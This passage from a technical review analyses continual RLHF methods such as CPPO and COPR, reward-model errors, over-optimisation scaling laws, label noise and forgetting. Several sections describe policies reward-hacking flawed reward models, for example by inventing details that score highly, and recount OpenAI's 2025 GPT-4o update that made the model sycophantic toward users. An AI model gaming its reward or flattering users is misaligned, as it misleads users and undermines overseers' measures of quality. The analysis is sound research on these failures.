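A method could forget little and still perform poorly. The ranking method RRHF lost only 0.011 on average, but its AA of 0.725 was one of the lowest. RRHF stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once the preferred one is more probable, so it has learned less that it could forget.

### Why the order of CPPO and COPR reverses

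CPPO outperforms COPR when only the subject changes. The table shows the results on the three groups of Reddit forums. The PPO figure comes from the CPPO paper because the COPR paper omits it.

| Method | AA | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with replay | 0.858 ± 0.022 | −0.021 |
| PPO | 0.874 ± 0.043 | −0.017 |
| COPR | 0.877 ± 0.010 | −0.001 |
| Iterated RLHF | 0.879 ± 0.049 | −0.0004 |
| CPPO, learnable weights | 0.890 ± 0.042 | −0.013 |

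Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to CPPO's reward model. They argue that MAS, which limits how much the reward model forgets, works adequately when the subject changes but restricts the model too much when the kind of task changes. This is plausible, because a reward model trained to judge dialogue needs to change more to judge film reviews than to judge answers about baking.

The scores only partly fit the idea that the reward model forgot earlier tasks. CPPO trailed COPR by 0.031 on film reviews, the last task, which is close to its average deficit of 0.036. If forgetting were the main problem, CPPO should have done well on this task and badly on older ones. The scores would fit better if a penalty had kept the reward model from learning the new task properly. The reward model's accuracy on each task would test this directly, but the COPR paper doesn't report it for CPPO.

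Unlike CPPO, COPR also had stored examples of the earlier tasks. That could explain part of COPR's advantage when the tasks differ, because penalties on new prompts then provide little information about old ones. Testing CPPO with a replay buffer would separate the buffer's effect from the reward model's.

The reversal may not be real, because CPPO's lead on the forums is only 0.013, well within the variation between its runs. The figures for CPPO and iterated RLHF are identical to those in the CPPO paper, so the team evidently reused them. COPR's AA was only 0.003 higher than that of plain PPO, which keeps no old data and has no special protection against forgetting. COPR's results did vary much less between runs, which helps a developer who can train only once.

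### COPR's ablations and diversity

Removing COPR's components one at a time produced the following results on the benchmark with three kinds of task.

| Version | AA | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Without the supervised loss | 0.772 | −0.017 |
| Every multiplier fixed at 1 | 0.759 | −0.028 |
| Ordinary replay in place of the constraints | 0.752 | −0.025 |
| Without the fitting loss | 0.733 | −0.044 |
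| Without the constraints | 0.712 | −0.056 |

The constraints matter most, as expected, because they are the only part of COPR that uses old data. With ordinary replay, which the preprint defines as applying COPR's own fitting loss to stored examples, COPR has an AA of 0.752, slightly below the 0.758 of DPO with replay. COPR's bounded targets therefore brought no advantage over DPO until the constraints were added. IPO's loss also has a finite stopping point, and IPO scored 0.022 below DPO, which is consistent with this result.

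Fixing the multipliers at 1 gives nearly the same method as ordinary replay. The threshold in each constraint is a constant, so it does not affect the gradient, leaving the fitting loss on stored examples with a larger weight. The scores are therefore close, at 0.759 and 0.752. The adjustable multipliers seem to account for most of the last 0.02 points, which is as large as COPR's whole lead over DPO.

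The supervised loss contributed only 0.006. Zhang and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the fitting loss already makes preferred responses more probable.

To test for preference collapse, Zhang and colleagues compared the diversity of the generated text.

| Writer | Distinct word pairs | Distinct words per segment | Entropy | Overlap between texts (self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.686 | 0.693 | 6.530 | 0.102 |
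| COPR | 0.661 | 0.704 | 6.322 | 0.097 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.497 | 0.599 | 5.146 | 0.142 |
| DPO with replay | 0.419 | 0.541 | 4.276 | 0.192 |

Higher values mean more variety in the first three columns, but lower values mean more variety in the last. COPR's text is close to human text in variety on all four measures, and DPO's is far less varied. DPO also steadily widened the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses in the replay buffer, as the theory predicts.

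The result is strong evidence that DPO with replay produced more repetitive text in this setup. It is weaker evidence about preference collapse, which concerns whether a policy still gives answers that a minority prefers, because a policy could use a varied vocabulary while always giving the answer most people prefer. A more direct test would be to sample many answers to one contested prompt and compare how often each position appears with how people voted. The comparison also leaves out IPO, so it doesn't show whether any loss with a stopping point would have preserved as much variety.

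GPT-4 and human assessors rated COPR above DPO and RRHF with replay on relevance, helpfulness, correctness, coherence and safety. GPT-4 scored each pair of answers in both orders, which was sensible because swapping them changed individual scores by a point in the paper's example. The human assessors produced their scores by modifying GPT-4's, so they are not an independent check. GPT-4's scores could also be generous, as when it gave 5 out of 5 to a COPR summary that copied the title of a post about an anxious girlfriend and added that the writer was looking for advice, but left out the events that had caused the trouble.

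### Comparisons by other teams

Six of CPPO's seven authors also worked on the published version of COPR, and the team built the benchmarks on which it compared the two methods. A team knows its own method best and has more reason to tune it than to tune a baseline, so results from other groups are particularly useful, though those groups were also promoting their own methods.

Qi and colleagues came closest to a replication when they ran CPPO on the two sets of Reddit posts. The score on relationship posts again rose after the second task, so the backward transfer was not limited to the original team's run. Qi and colleagues' own method, COFS-DPO, improved by more with the help of stored samples, so the effect is not unique to CPPO either.

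Li and colleagues' six-task experiment is more demanding than any in the original papers, which use sequences of two or three tasks. Their reimplementation of CPPO performed far worse than LifeAlign, which agrees with the COPR paper's finding that CPPO performs poorly when the kind of task changes. The reimplementation may also have missed details that mattered in the original, and the published description of CPPO does not specify several of them.

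## Overfitting, noise and errors in the reward model

Most of the scores in these experiments came from reward models, and CPPO also uses a reward model to set how strongly the policy learns from each response. An error in that model can therefore change what the policy learns and how strongly it retains what it learns.

### Four problems with overlapping names

Overfitting usually means fitting the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers, and noise usually means errors in labels. In CPPO, both words refer instead to combinations of a response's probability and its reward. The table separates four problems that tend to be confused when these terms are used.

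| Problem | Example | What CPPO can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The policy often writes a response that scores badly | Most summaries repeat the post's first sentence | High probability and low reward, which CPPO calls overfitting |
| The policy seldom writes a response, and it scores badly | A summary breaks off halfway | Low probability and low reward, which CPPO calls noisy |
| People gave wrong or inconsistent labels | A tired labeller marks the worse summary | Nothing, because CPPO sees only the reward model's score |
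| The policy exploits an error in the reward model | A summary earns a high score for a detail it invented | High reward, as for a good response |

CPPO detects only the first two problems, and only if the reward model scores the response correctly. CPPO has no independent measure of quality, so it can't distinguish a bad response from a good one that the reward model undervalues.

### When the score is wrong

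A wrong score has different consequences for each of CPPO's types.

| Type | Possible error | Effect of CPPO's weights |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance | The policy already has a bad habit that the reward model likes | Strengthens both the habit and the tie to the earlier policy |
| Overfitting | The policy has a good habit that the reward model undervalues | Unlearns the good habit faster |
| High-variance | The policy has stumbled on an exploit | Learns the exploit faster, with less resistance from the earlier policy |
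| Noisy | The policy has found a rare good response that the reward model undervalues | Limits the damage, but the response stays rare |

Normal responses keep weights of 1, so a wrong score affects them much as it would under PPO with a uniform retention penalty.

The high-variance type, an unlikely response with a high score, carries the greatest risk. The response may be a real improvement or may exploit an error in the reward model, and CPPO raises the learning weight α and lowers the retention weight β in both cases.

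Suppose 99% of a policy's summaries are sound and the other 1% end with a plea for advice that the post never made. Sound summaries score 2.0, which is the batch mean. A careful reader would give a summary with the invented plea 0.9, but the reward model gives it 3.7. In the earlier worked example, the corrected heuristic formulas gave a rare response α = 1.41 and β = 0.50 when it scored 3.7, and α = 0.59 and β = 0.71 when it scored 0.9.

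The next table shows how common the invented plea is once learning and retention balance. The calculation holds the weights fixed and leaves out clipping and PPO's ordinary KL penalty.

| Weights | With the correct score, 0.9 | With the mistaken score, 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| α and β both 1 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| CPPO's weights | 0.6% | 8.8% |

The reward model's accuracy matters more with CPPO's weights than with uniform weights. The scoring error makes the plea about twice as common with uniform weights and almost nine times as common with CPPO's. If 3.7 were the correct score, this faster change would be an advantage, because the policy would adopt a good response sooner.

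If the plea becomes common enough to count as high-performance, β rises. This helps during the same task, because the retention penalty pulls the policy back towards $\pi_{t-1}$, which seldom wrote the plea. When the next task begins, however, the penalty pulls towards the newly finished policy instead, and so helps preserve the habit of writing the plea.

How far should a developer trust a high score? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case in which the score is the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both are normally distributed and the error averages zero, the expected true reward is

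$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\text{score}]=\mu+(\text{score}-\mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward. With a mean of 2.0 and errors that vary as much as true quality, a score of 3.7 implies an expected quality of 2.85. If the errors vary three times as much, it implies only 2.43. A high score is still good news on average, which supports CPPO's choice to learn from such responses. But the reward model may well make larger errors on unlikely responses, if people compared few responses like them, and that would be a reason to discount their scores instead of giving them extra weight.

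A second reward model could help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested worst-case optimisation, which trains the policy on the lowest score from several reward models. If the second model gave the invented plea 1.2, the policy would train on that score, CPPO would class the response as normal, and the plea would become rarer. This works only if the reward models make different mistakes, and the policy takes longer to learn good responses that one model undervalues.

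### What bad and unlikely responses can teach

CPPO's treatment of noisy responses has the opposite drawback, because it weakens learning from low scores, which are useful information about what to avoid. In the example with the correct score, the plea settles at 0.6% with or without CPPO's weights, since CPPO lowers α and β together. The main effect is slower learning, which matters when a rare response is dangerous. If a policy gives harmful medical advice once in 1,000 responses, most batches will contain no example of it, and when one does appear, CPPO learns from it at roughly half strength.

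Evidence about single tokens, though not whole responses, also supports restraining unlikely text. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 5% therefore has a gradient about 19 times as large as one with a probability of 95% and the same advantage.

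In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning logic puzzles, updating only the tokens with probabilities below 25% changed the probabilities of likely tokens more than updating the likely tokens themselves did. This interference moved many token probabilities in the wrong direction. Among tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 75%, slightly fewer than half became more probable after an update, although all of them should have.

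Their simplest remedy multiplies each token's advantage by $1-a+a\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability and $a$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $a=0.3$, a token with a probability of 5% keeps 72% of its advantage, and one with 95% keeps 99%. On the logic puzzles, this improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9% over ordinary GRPO. Updating unlikely tokens before likely ones improved it by 38.5%, and combining the two methods improved it by 46.2%.

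This rule treats noisy responses as CPPO does, but not high-variance ones. It doesn't use the reward, so it weakens the update for an unlikely token even when the response scores well, whereas CPPO strengthens the update for unlikely responses with high scores. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that responses with a positive advantage contribute more to learning than those with a negative advantage, which gives some support to CPPO's neglect of rare failures.

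Later work suggests a limit on how far developers should reduce the weight of unlikely tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that these tokens account for most of the gradient, but reports that excluding them from training worsens performance. The most important changes its models learned were in those tokens. The two results are compatible because moderately reducing the tokens' weight is a different intervention from removing them.

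The balance also shifts as training continues on the same batch. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that unlikely tokens dominate while the policy is still close to the one that generated the responses. As the policy moves away, clipping removes most of their contribution and likely tokens dominate instead. CPPO makes 256 updates on each batch, so keeping α fixed for the whole batch may affect early and late updates differently.

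All three papers study reasoning tasks in which the reward comes from checking the answer. In these tasks, a rare response that earns a high reward usually has the right answer, so the results provide little evidence about rare responses that exploit a learned reward model. COPR partly avoids such exploitation because the preferred responses it trains on come from human rankings. It can safely give an unlikely response full weight if people ranked that response correctly.

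### CPPO's 100,000-step run

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CPPO does not prevent over-optimisation. Their usual summarisation run makes 25,600 updates per task, in 100 batches of 256. They also trained the small version of GPT-2 for 100,000 updates, or 390 batches, which they call epochs. By the end of this longer run, the training reward model gave the test summaries much higher scores than the reference reward model did. Zhang and colleagues warn that both PPO and CPPO can produce poor summaries that get high rewards.

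A gap between two reward models' raw scores is weak evidence by itself, but Zhang and colleagues also describe a policy that increasingly optimised reward at the expense of quality. They don't say whether the policy was trained with PPO or CPPO.

The long run lasted about four times as long as a normal one, so it doesn't prove that the main results had the same problem. But a continual method adds training with every task, and four tasks of normal length come to 102,400 updates. Updating the reward model between tasks may correct some of the errors that the policy has been exploiting, but it may also leave many in place, particularly when MAS restricts how much the reward model can change.

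Zhang and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to train another reward model and use it to monitor the policy. A developer without the old data couldn't train one like the reference model Zhang and colleagues used, and that model probably shares some of the training reward model's mistakes anyway.

Early stopping, the second remedy, ends training when an external measure of quality stops improving. In continual learning, this measure should include the old tasks, which again requires keeping at least some old prompts. Otherwise, a developer might stop when performance on the new task peaks, after performance on an earlier one has declined.

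Their third remedy is a larger policy. They cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that larger policies are less susceptible to over-optimisation, but that paper's results don't support it. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one performed better overall and gained less from training, but the gap between its training score and its true score was almost the same as for the smaller one, and true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are not much evidence. Gao and colleagues did find that larger reward models helped.

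### How over-optimisation grows

Gao and colleagues provided the standard way to measure over-optimisation. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, as the source of true preferences. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained the policy on a proxy's score and used the gold model to measure its real progress.

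With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

for PPO, and $d\,(a-b\,d)$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two methods. The score first rises and then falls. For PPO, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

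$$d^*=e^{a/b-1}.$$

Small changes in $b$ can move this peak a long way. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.30$, the best policy is at a KL divergence of 106, but lowering $b$ to 0.25 moves it to 403. A developer who slightly overestimates the reward model's reliability could therefore train far beyond the best point. In the experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of $b$.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, so it worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it also holds for CPPO's retention penalty, which acts much like a KL penalty, that penalty would delay over-optimisation without making the reward model any safer to optimise.

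Methods without a reward model can also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that, under methods such as DPO, the PPO formula also describes how often GPT-4 prefers a policy's responses as KL divergence changes. The formula's error is about half that of a quadratic curve. COPR's bounded targets may reduce overoptimisation, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how quality changes with KL divergence.

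In newer work, Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they used the gold model to label the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy model on the labels, and then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and gains diminished after the third round. After one round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200, whereas after four rounds, policies that restarted from the supervised model in each round kept a positive score at such divergences. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, was clearly worse.

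Average scores showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round.

The starting policy also mattered. Restarting from the supervised model in each round was the most robust choice. When each round continued from the previous policy and the reward model learned from a sample of the comparisons, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement, but runs that had over-optimised badly still didn't recover.

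These results raise a concern about CPPO, which continues from the previous policy and updates its reward model only on new comparisons. In the published experiments, those comparisons came from a fixed dataset, so unlike in iterated RLHF, they didn't correct the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. But CPPO restrains the policy much more. Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, while CPPO's summarisation runs started at 0.1 and added the retention penalty. CPPO also carries its reward model forward from task to task, while Wolf and colleagues trained a new one each time. Nobody has run CPPO in their setting, so we don't know how likely it is to fail in the same way.

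Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy can improve the expected reward by at most

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof combines a limit on how much a policy within divergence $K$ can concentrate its probability on good responses with the fact that training can't identify which responses are good if no comparison includes them.

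Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. If $pM$ rises from 100 to 1,000, the limit set by the data rises by only 20%, from $3.26\sigma$ to $3.90\sigma$. The formula also suggests that the divergence $K$ permitted during training should grow roughly in line with $\log(pM)$. With a smaller $K$, training leaves information unused, and with a larger one it risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

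Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one with PPO. The theory also assumes that the base policy has no information about the rewards. This assumption is doubtful after the first task in continual learning, because the base policy has already learned from earlier preferences.

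### Training on wrong labels

People label preferences less consistently than the gold models in these experiments usually did. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are noisy, and argues that reward models memorise such errors.

That estimate of nearly 39% seems very high if labellers make mistakes independently. Two such labellers would agree only 52% of the time, barely more than by chance. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers would correspond to an error rate of about 16%. The datasets and labellers differ, so the two error rates needn't match. But if the higher one is right, many of the errors are probably concentrated in particular kinds of comparison or reflect biases that labellers share.

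Researchers often use a simple method to simulate errors in preference labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which picks a fixed share of pairs at random and swaps the preferred and rejected responses. If 80% of people prefer response A, swapping 25% of the labels reduces the share that favour A to 65%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between A and the other response falls from 1.39 to 0.62, so A still ranks higher.

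Reward models tolerate this kind of noise fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces some training labels with arbitrary ones and tests the reward model on RewardBench, a set of comparisons where guessing scores about 0.5.

| Share of arbitrary labels | RewardBench accuracy in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.757 |
| 100% | 0.532 |

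An arbitrary label can be right by chance, so fewer labels are wrong than the first column suggests. Aouad and colleagues also trained proxy models on labels that disagreed with the gold model's ranking 33.6% of the time. The gold score still rose with more data in roughly the predicted way, although the fit was looser, at 95% to 96%. More comparisons therefore helped despite the noise, but the noise may still have done harm.

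Labelling errors are more dangerous when they are concentrated on one kind of prompt than when they are random. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, most labels are still right for every kind of prompt. If they all occur on the 15% of prompts where users want emotional support, two-thirds of the labels on those prompts are wrong. The reward model then learns the wrong preference for those prompts, though its overall accuracy may still look good. More data of the same kind only makes it more confident in that preference.

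*CleanRM* (2026) argues that real preference noise varies from sample to sample. Some annotators value emotional validation, for example, and may choose a response that others would consider worse. Corrections that assume one error rate for the whole dataset don't fit such data, so the paper proposes guiding training with a small set of verified labels. In continual learning, a developer could verify some comparisons from each new batch before updating the reward model. This would address label errors before the reward model learns them, whereas CPPO's weights act only afterwards.

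Good accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), adding label noise slightly raised the test accuracy of one DPO variant, perhaps because the noise discouraged the model from overfitting weak preferences, but the win rate of its generated responses tended to fall.

Noise seems to do more harm when it directly determines the reward. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) corrupts the answers used to check a model's solutions. Accuracy falls steadily as noise increases, with measurable losses at 20% to 30% noise and no safe threshold. At 50% noise, every modified algorithm tested scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. A wrong answer key always rewards the wrong solution to that problem, whereas a preference reward model can average out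 random errors across similar comparisons. The result is thus weak evidence of how much preference noise RLHF can tolerate, but it suggests that changing the policy algorithm can't fully compensate for bad feedback.

### Mistakes that outlast their task

A method that prevents forgetting also preserves mistakes. Suppose the reward model for task 1 overrated summaries with an invented plea for advice, and the policy now writes them 60% of the time. In task 2, a better reward model correctly scores these summaries at 0.9 and sound ones at 2.0. With both of CPPO's weights at 1 and no other restraint, the share of summaries with a plea falls only to 46%. If CPPO classes them as overfitting and sets α to 1.41 and β to 0.71, the share falls to 40%. These weights help here because the new score is right, but staying close to the old policy still preserves much of the error.

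The correction may be even weaker on the old task's prompts, because the policy unlearns the habit there only if what it learns on new prompts carries over.

COPR preserves wrong labels more directly. Its replay buffer held about 1,760 dialogue prompts from Anthropic's comparisons. If the estimated 38.97% noise rate applied to this sample, about 690 of the stored rankings would be wrong. COPR's constraint would then hold the policy to those rankings and treat any later improvement on them as forgetting.

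A small buffer also makes ordinary overfitting more likely. The policy can satisfy COPR's constraint by learning the right relative probabilities for the stored responses without preserving the general preference behind them. The average error on the buffer then stays low while performance on old prompts outside it declines. The risk grows with the number of tasks because the policy trains on the same stored examples for each new task.

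Rare subjects are affected most. If a subject accounts for 35 of 35,000 examples, a random 5% sample will contain fewer than two of them on average, and none about 17% of the time. When the sample contains only one or two, a single wrong label can determine what the policy retains about the subject.

Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score over a single pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. This is indirect evidence that repeating examples can't replace having more varied ones. The experiment concerned reward models in a single task, so it doesn't measure how quickly a policy overfits a buffer. A developer could measure this directly by holding out a second sample of old examples and comparing the policy's error on it with its error on the buffer.

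### A new signal with too much weight

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a new source of feedback can damage a deployed model even when the feedback is genuine. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) gives the company's explanation.

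The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this change and others, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Suppose, for example, that the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1.0, and users' ratings favour the flattering answer by 1.5. If the ratings have 20% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by $0.8-0.3=0.5$. If they have 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

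Many users probably did like the answers they approved, so the ratings were not necessarily wrong labels. The mistake was to treat momentary approval as a measure of answer quality. Cleaning the labels would not have solved this, and neither would a larger reward model that predicted the same ratings more accurately.

CPPO's weights might have made such an update worse. An unusually flattering answer would at first be unlikely but score highly, so CPPO would learn it faster and weaken the penalty for moving away from the earlier, less sycophantic policy. A uniform retention penalty would at least have slowed the change.

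The usual checks also failed. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in small tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It could reverse the decision within days because it had kept the earlier model. Keeping an earlier model is a safeguard that doesn't depend on any reward model being right.

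## How much reinforcement learning forgets, and the alternatives of replay and retraining

Retention penalties and replay buffers are worth adding only if ordinary training would cause a lot of forgetting. Three studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). All three used *on-policy* methods, in which the policy learns from responses it has just generated, as in PPO and CPPO.

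### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They compared SFT with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty for GRPO. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. As GRPO improved the model on the new task, its scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. When SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task, those scores fell substantially, most sharply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

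In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with SFT on responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the results for their two larger models. The gain is the percentage-point rise in accuracy on the training task, and the drop is the average fall on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
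|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT taught both models to follow instructions better than GRPO did, but it also caused more forgetting. GRPO caused almost none in five of the six cases.

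Training on a long sequence of tasks is the setting closest to CPPO's. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. Accuracy fell from its best value by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. Final accuracy averaged 54.0% with SFT and 60.0% with GRPO, compared with 62.9% for SFT on all seven tasks together.

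GRPO also learned less on some of these tasks. It finished at 41.3% on questions about pathology images, while SFT reached 62.2%. ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, forgot only 3.8 points but averaged 53.9%, no better than SFT. Lai and colleagues gave SFT a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain part of the difference in forgetting. *RL's Razor* is more convincing on this point because it compares the methods across many settings for each.

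### Why on-policy training stays close to the old policy

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the policy already writes, whereas SFT pulls the policy towards the demonstrated responses even if the policy was unlikely to write them. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training therefore favours solutions to a new task that have a small KL divergence from the starting policy.

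Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt. A is wrong, while B and C are equally right. Training continues until the probability of A is 1%.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Idealised reinforcement learning | 1% | 74% | 25% | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| Small gradient steps on three separate scores | 1% | 95% | 4% | 1.02 | 2.20 |
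| SFT on demonstrations of B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1.10 | 2.33 |
| SFT on demonstrations of C | 1% | 1% | 98% | 2.16 | 3.25 |

The four trained policies are equally accurate, but the one trained by SFT on demonstrations of C has moved much further from the starting policy than the others. Idealised reinforcement learning keeps B three times as likely as C, as it was at the start. This follows from a lemma in *RL's Razor*, which shows that sampling responses from a policy and keeping only the successful ones gives the distribution with the smallest KL(new‖old) of any that always succeeds.

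The paper extends this result to policy-gradient training under idealised conditions, but ordinary gradient steps can depart from it. In the example, they favour B because it appears more often in the samples and so receives more reinforcement. The resulting policy is still much closer to the old one than the policy produced by SFT on demonstrations of C.

SFT on a 3:1 mixture of B and C would reach the same policy as idealised reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image, and measured how well it still recognised clothes. SFT on the labels with the smallest possible KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning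 therefore seems to come from which responses the policy learns, and reinforcement learning is one way of finding suitable ones.

Lai and colleagues offer another explanation, that GRPO does not update the policy on prompts from which it has nothing useful to learn. When all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the prompt causes no update. When they removed prompts that the model could not yet answer, forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5. But Chen and colleagues also found little forgetting with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare a response with others to the same prompt. Their results favour on-policy data as the main reason for the low forgetting.

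### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

KL(old‖new) on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. Distance between parameters, weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), explained only 58% in the digit experiment. This favours function regularisation over weight regularisation.

This is compatible with the earlier two-parameter example, in which the same divergence on new prompts went with very different changes on old ones. *RL's Razor* compares different training runs on the same old and new tasks, while the example kept the training fixed and changed the old prompts. KL divergence can therefore rank training runs by forgetting on one pair of tasks, but the same divergence may cause a different amount of forgetting on another pair.

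Chen and colleagues' results fit this reading. Across models, methods and tasks, KL divergence and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. When the smaller Qwen model imitated its own initial correct responses, training on general knowledge gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while training on instructions gave a divergence of 25.0 and a drop of only 3.0 points. Even within a single task, higher divergence did not always mean more forgetting. For the smaller Llama model on general knowledge, SFT on another model's responses gave a higher divergence than SFT on the model's own responses (48.4 against 39.3) but a smaller drop (28.9 against 34.6 points).

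### What is left for a retention penalty to do

Ablations suggest that an explicit KL penalty has a limited effect on forgetting, even if KL divergence predicts it. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO and found much the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. In Lai and colleagues' sequence of tasks, average accuracy was 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it. However, removing the penalty made training unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart several times from earlier checkpoints.

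The three-response example suggests why. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the optimal policy is the idealised policy in the table, where B is three times as likely as C. A larger coefficient leaves that ratio unchanged and only makes the wrong answer more likely. At equal accuracy, the penalty therefore does not improve on idealised on-policy training, though it can correct the drift towards B that ordinary gradient steps cause.

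CPPO's results look less surprising given this. Plain PPO forgot almost nothing on the three groups of Reddit forums, and CPPO's advantage on the summaries came largely from steadier learning. COPR needs more protection against forgetting because it trains on ranked responses that the policy did not generate, and it forgot more without its constraints.

But most of this evidence comes from rewards that a program can check. Such a checker gives B and C the same score, which a learned reward model would almost never do. If a reward model scores A at 0, B at 0.9 and C at 1.0, B is still 1.8 times as likely as C at a KL coefficient of 0.2. At 0.01, C has more than 99.9% of the probability. A difference of 0.1, which may be just error, has then pushed the policy to the most distant solution. An explicit penalty may therefore matter more in RLHF than these studies suggest.

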